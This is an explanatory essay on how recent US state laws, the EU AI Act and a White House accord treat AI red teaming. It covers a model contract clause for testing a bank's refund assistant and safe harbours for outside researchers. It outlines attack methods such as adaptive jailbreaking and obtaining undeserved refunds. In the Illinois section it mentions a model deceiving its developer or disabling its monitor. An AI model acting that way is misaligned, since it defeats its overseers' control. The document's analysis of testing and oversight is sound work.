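Colorado's 2024 AI Act used the term "red teaming" in a legal defence. The Act regulated "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a loan, and required reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company sued by the attorney general could defend itself by showing that it had cured a violation it had discovered through users' feedback, an internal review, or adversarial testing or red teaming as NIST, the US standards agency, "defined or used" those terms. The company also had to be following a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

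NIST's security glossary requires red teaming to involve a simulated attack, but its profile for generative AI does not. Colorado's reference to NIST probably allowed both meanings, because it included NIST's usage as well as its definitions. A bank that had found bias in its loan software by comparing approval rates would have struggled to call this red teaming under the glossary, but it could have called it an internal review, which was also enough.

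Nobody ever used the defence, because Colorado postponed the Act and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the state dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that it also dropped the affirmative defences. A company that wrote its testing plan around NIST's terms to prepare for the 2024 Act may still have a good plan, but can no longer use it to claim that defence.

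Texas has a similar defence, in force since 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The chapter defines neither term, but this again matters less than one might expect because ordinary testing is enough. If bank staff discovered a violation by asking the assistant 500 routine questions, the bank could rely on the defence without claiming that they were a red team.

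More importantly, Colorado required the company to cure the violation, but the Texas defence refers only to discovering it. A separate provision gives a company 60 days after the attorney general's notice to fix the problem and avoid a lawsuit. Read literally, the two provisions would let a company find a violation by testing, ignore both the violation and the notice, and still escape liability. A court might well resist that reading. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which created the law, requires courts to interpret it broadly to promote responsible AI and protect individuals, and excusing a company that knew about a harm and left it alone would do neither.

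The defence also doesn't suit the offences well. Most of the prohibitions on private companies concern intentional acts, such as deploying a system with the aim of encouraging suicide or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company normally knows its own intentions without red teaming. The defence might help if one employee had secretly built the system that way and the company's testers found out. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't, with up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

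Lawyers' summaries can make such defences look broader than they are. Baker Botts lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a separate safe harbour, but the statute makes it a condition attached to another way of discovering a violation, an internal review. A company that follows NIST's profile but discovers no violation doesn't clearly qualify. The attorney general can also require a company to disclose a system's "known limitations" during an investigation, and a red-team report that supports the defence is also evidence of what the company knew and when.

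### Laws that rely on auditors

Several measures from 2026 rely on audits instead. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement covers companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

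The substantive provisions of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* do not mention red teaming or adversarial testing. The act requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards, but the developer chooses the kind of assessment.

Red teaming can still become binding if a developer promises it. Suppose the bank's supplier is large enough for the law to apply, and its framework commits it to "expert red teaming before every major release". In practice, the supplier runs 1,000 fixed prompts. The auditor must report whether the supplier has substantially complied, so she has to decide what it meant by "expert red teaming". If she finds that the supplier broke its promise, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million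 for each later one, which are small fines for a company of that size. The supplier's lawyers may prefer to promise "appropriate testing" next year, since auditing a company against its own commitments gives it a reason to commit to less.

The Illinois law's incident-reporting rule also depends on the purpose of a test. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A developer would not have to report a model that disables its monitor in a red-team exercise designed to elicit that, but might have to if the model did the same during a routine programming test. Developers would do well to record the purpose of each exercise beforehand, since a purpose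 recalled after an incident will be less convincing.

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a way of designating *independent verification organisations*, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not mention red teaming. An applicant for designation must list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use, so it could propose red teaming as a methodology or propose only benchmarks.

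According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, so anyone the model injured would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant to a claim for harm but not conclusive. This is the better rule while nobody knows how well such audits predict harm. It lets a court give more weight to an audit in which skilled people attacked the system for a month than to one in which they only read its policies.

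The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the legislature's official summary, which doesn't mention red teaming. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on no unregistered person may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". SB 813 uses the same phrase for an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses it in the same sense, a security firm that attacks a legally required safeguard and reports whether it works might have to register. Calling the job red teaming might not exempt the firm, since a regulator would presumably look at the work rather than its name.

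The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Red teaming is not among the reported commitments. An auditor could ask to see red-team results, but nobody could sue a signatory under the accord for refusing.

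| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Red teaming | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | An example of the adversarial testing it requires | Duty on providers, with fines |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Repealed before it took effect | Named in a defence, by reference to NIST | None |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | The old defence is gone | Transparency duties and consumer rights |
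| Texas HB 149 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Named in a defence, undefined | Can prevent liability |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Omitted | Yearly audit, with fines |
| California SB 813 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Omitted | Voluntary audit that a court may consider |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registration required from 2029 | Absent from the official summary | Only registered auditors may do covered audits |
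| White House accord | Signed by six companies | Not among the reported commitments | None |

### What the bank should write in its contract

Buyers have no legislature to add broader wording around the term, and sellers know this. OWASP's criteria for choosing an AI red-teaming firm list reliance on a stock library of jailbreak prompts as a warning sign. By these criteria, a better firm designs attacks around the client's own system, including its tools and data, carries them out over several messages and provides evidence that the client can reproduce. Prompt lists are still a cheap way to find obvious weaknesses before more expensive human testing begins, but a client who pays for human testing should receive more than the results of a prompt list.

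Suppose the bank is hiring a firm to test the refund assistant, and its purchasing department proposes this clause:

> The Contractor shall carry out comprehensive AI red teaming of the Assistant in line with industry best practice and shall report all significant vulnerabilities.

The firm could run 1,000 packaged prompts overnight, report three rude replies and send an invoice for $60,000. The bank would find it hard to refuse payment. "Comprehensive" has no measure, the industry has no settled best practice, and the firm can decide for itself what is significant. The bank could check this version:

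> 1. The Contractor shall attack the version of the Assistant named in Schedule A, in the Bank's staging copy, with the instructions, tools and payment rules planned for launch.
> 2. The testers shall try to obtain refunds that the Bank's policy does not allow, first as a customer with an ordinary login and then as a ring that controls 2,000 accounts.
> 3. Two testers whom the Bank has approved by name shall spend at least 120 hours between them on attacks of their own choosing. Time spent running prepared prompt lists does not count.
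> 4. The testers shall adapt their attacks to the Assistant's replies. They shall log every attempt, including failures, and note why they changed method.
> 5. An attack succeeds if the test ledger shows a payment and two of the Bank's refund specialists separately judge it undeserved. The testers shall repeat each successful attack 100 times from new accounts and report how often it works.
> 6. The Contractor shall deliver the full log and a list of what it did not test within ten working days of the last attack.
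> 7. After the Bank's repairs, the testers shall repeat the successful attacks and spend 20 further hours on variations.
> 8. The fee depends on delivery of items 1 to 7 and not on the number of vulnerabilities found.

The clause no longer uses the term "red teaming," and the bank is no worse off. The fourth item distinguishes adaptive testing from running a packaged list of prompts. The bank can check this by picking ten sequences from the log and seeing whether later messages respond to earlier refusals.

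The longer clause will deter some cheap bidders, and perhaps a good one who dislikes paperwork. A tester can still fill 120 hours with weak attacks, so the bank should also check the firm's earlier work. The clause also concentrates on refunds, so a tester who notices the assistant revealing another customer's balance needs permission to follow it up. The bank could reserve 20 of the hours for anything unexpected the testers find.

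Paying a red team per vulnerability would fill its report with trivial findings, and paying a bonus for a clean result would be worse. Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, and California tells its agency to check whether verification organisations have the same rule. But a red-team contract could defensibly offer a bonus for each new route to an undeserved refund, because red teamers, unlike auditors, are supposed to want the system to fail.

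### Testers without permission

The bank can authorise attacks on its own assistant, but the model inside it belongs to the supplier. Suppliers' terms of service often forbid what red teams do. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have barred customers from bypassing its safety mitigations. If the bank's testers spend a week trying to jailbreak the assistant, the supplier may detect this and suspend the bank's account, which would also interrupt customer service. Before the test, the bank should get written permission from the supplier that lists the test dates and the accounts the testers will use.

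Independent researchers usually have no contract that could give them permission to test a model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of service and account bans deter people from testing models in the public interest. Researchers who find a dangerous flaw may lose access mid-project or fear a lawsuit if they publish. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but these let the company choose who examines its models.

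Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments for AI companies. A *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A *technical safe harbour* protects those testers' accounts from suspension. To prevent abuse of the technical safe harbour, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or give suspended users a fair and transparent appeal.

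The obvious objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise would cover only people who had kept to the rules, which a company can judge afterwards from what they did, so it would not protect someone who sold the jailbreak he found. This works for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company watching somebody extract instructions for a weapon has to act within minutes and can't wait to see whether he files a report. Vetting researchers in advance solves this but favours people with university posts over the self-taught hobbyists who find many of the best jailbreaks.

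A company's promise also binds only that company. If a researcher testing the bank's assistant sees other customers' balances, those customers can still complain and a prosecutor can still act. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges for good-faith security research. It is less clear that this policy covers someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign names, because a security specialist may not regard unfairness as a vulnerability. A narrow definition of red teaming would leave that tester at legal risk, even though many AI companies say they want this work done.

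Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models after release. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators don't, for example, deliberately disrupt the service or misuse personal data. These promises resemble both safe harbours, but they do little for evaluators to whom the company hasn't given access.

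### Should the law define red teaming?

Supporters of a statutory definition can argue that a company facing a €600 million fine deserves to know what it has to do. Legislatures debate in public and answer to voters, while standards committees consist largely of experts sent by interested companies that can afford it. Standards also take time to write. The planned ISO/IEC specification on red teaming was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the Commission could already punish providers for inadequate adversarial testing.

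The case for leaving the definition to standards bodies is that they can revise it without another vote when products change. Specialists are also more likely to know which methods still work.

Colorado tried to combine the two by giving the term whatever meaning NIST gives it. This keeps the law up to date, but it also means that NIST officials editing a glossary can change who escapes liability in Colorado, perhaps without realising it. The approach also works only if NIST uses the term consistently.

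A single legal definition of red teaming would be a mistake, because the danger of defining it too loosely or too narrowly depends on how the law uses the term. If the law requires red teaming but defines it loosely, companies can do too little, though a regulator may correct this by insisting on the state of the art. If red teaming is a legal defence, a loose definition excuses people who should be liable, and the regulator can do little about it. If the law protects outside researchers who do red teaming, the danger is a narrow definition, which leaves honest people open to a lawsuit.

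Legislators can avoid most of these problems by describing the conduct they want and leaving the methods to standards bodies. A law could require people who don't report to the product's manager to spend a stated time trying to defeat its safeguards, and to record their failed attempts. Texas could have limited its defence to companies that found a violation before anyone complained and promptly fixed it, so that courts wouldn't have to decide whether the people who found it were a red team.
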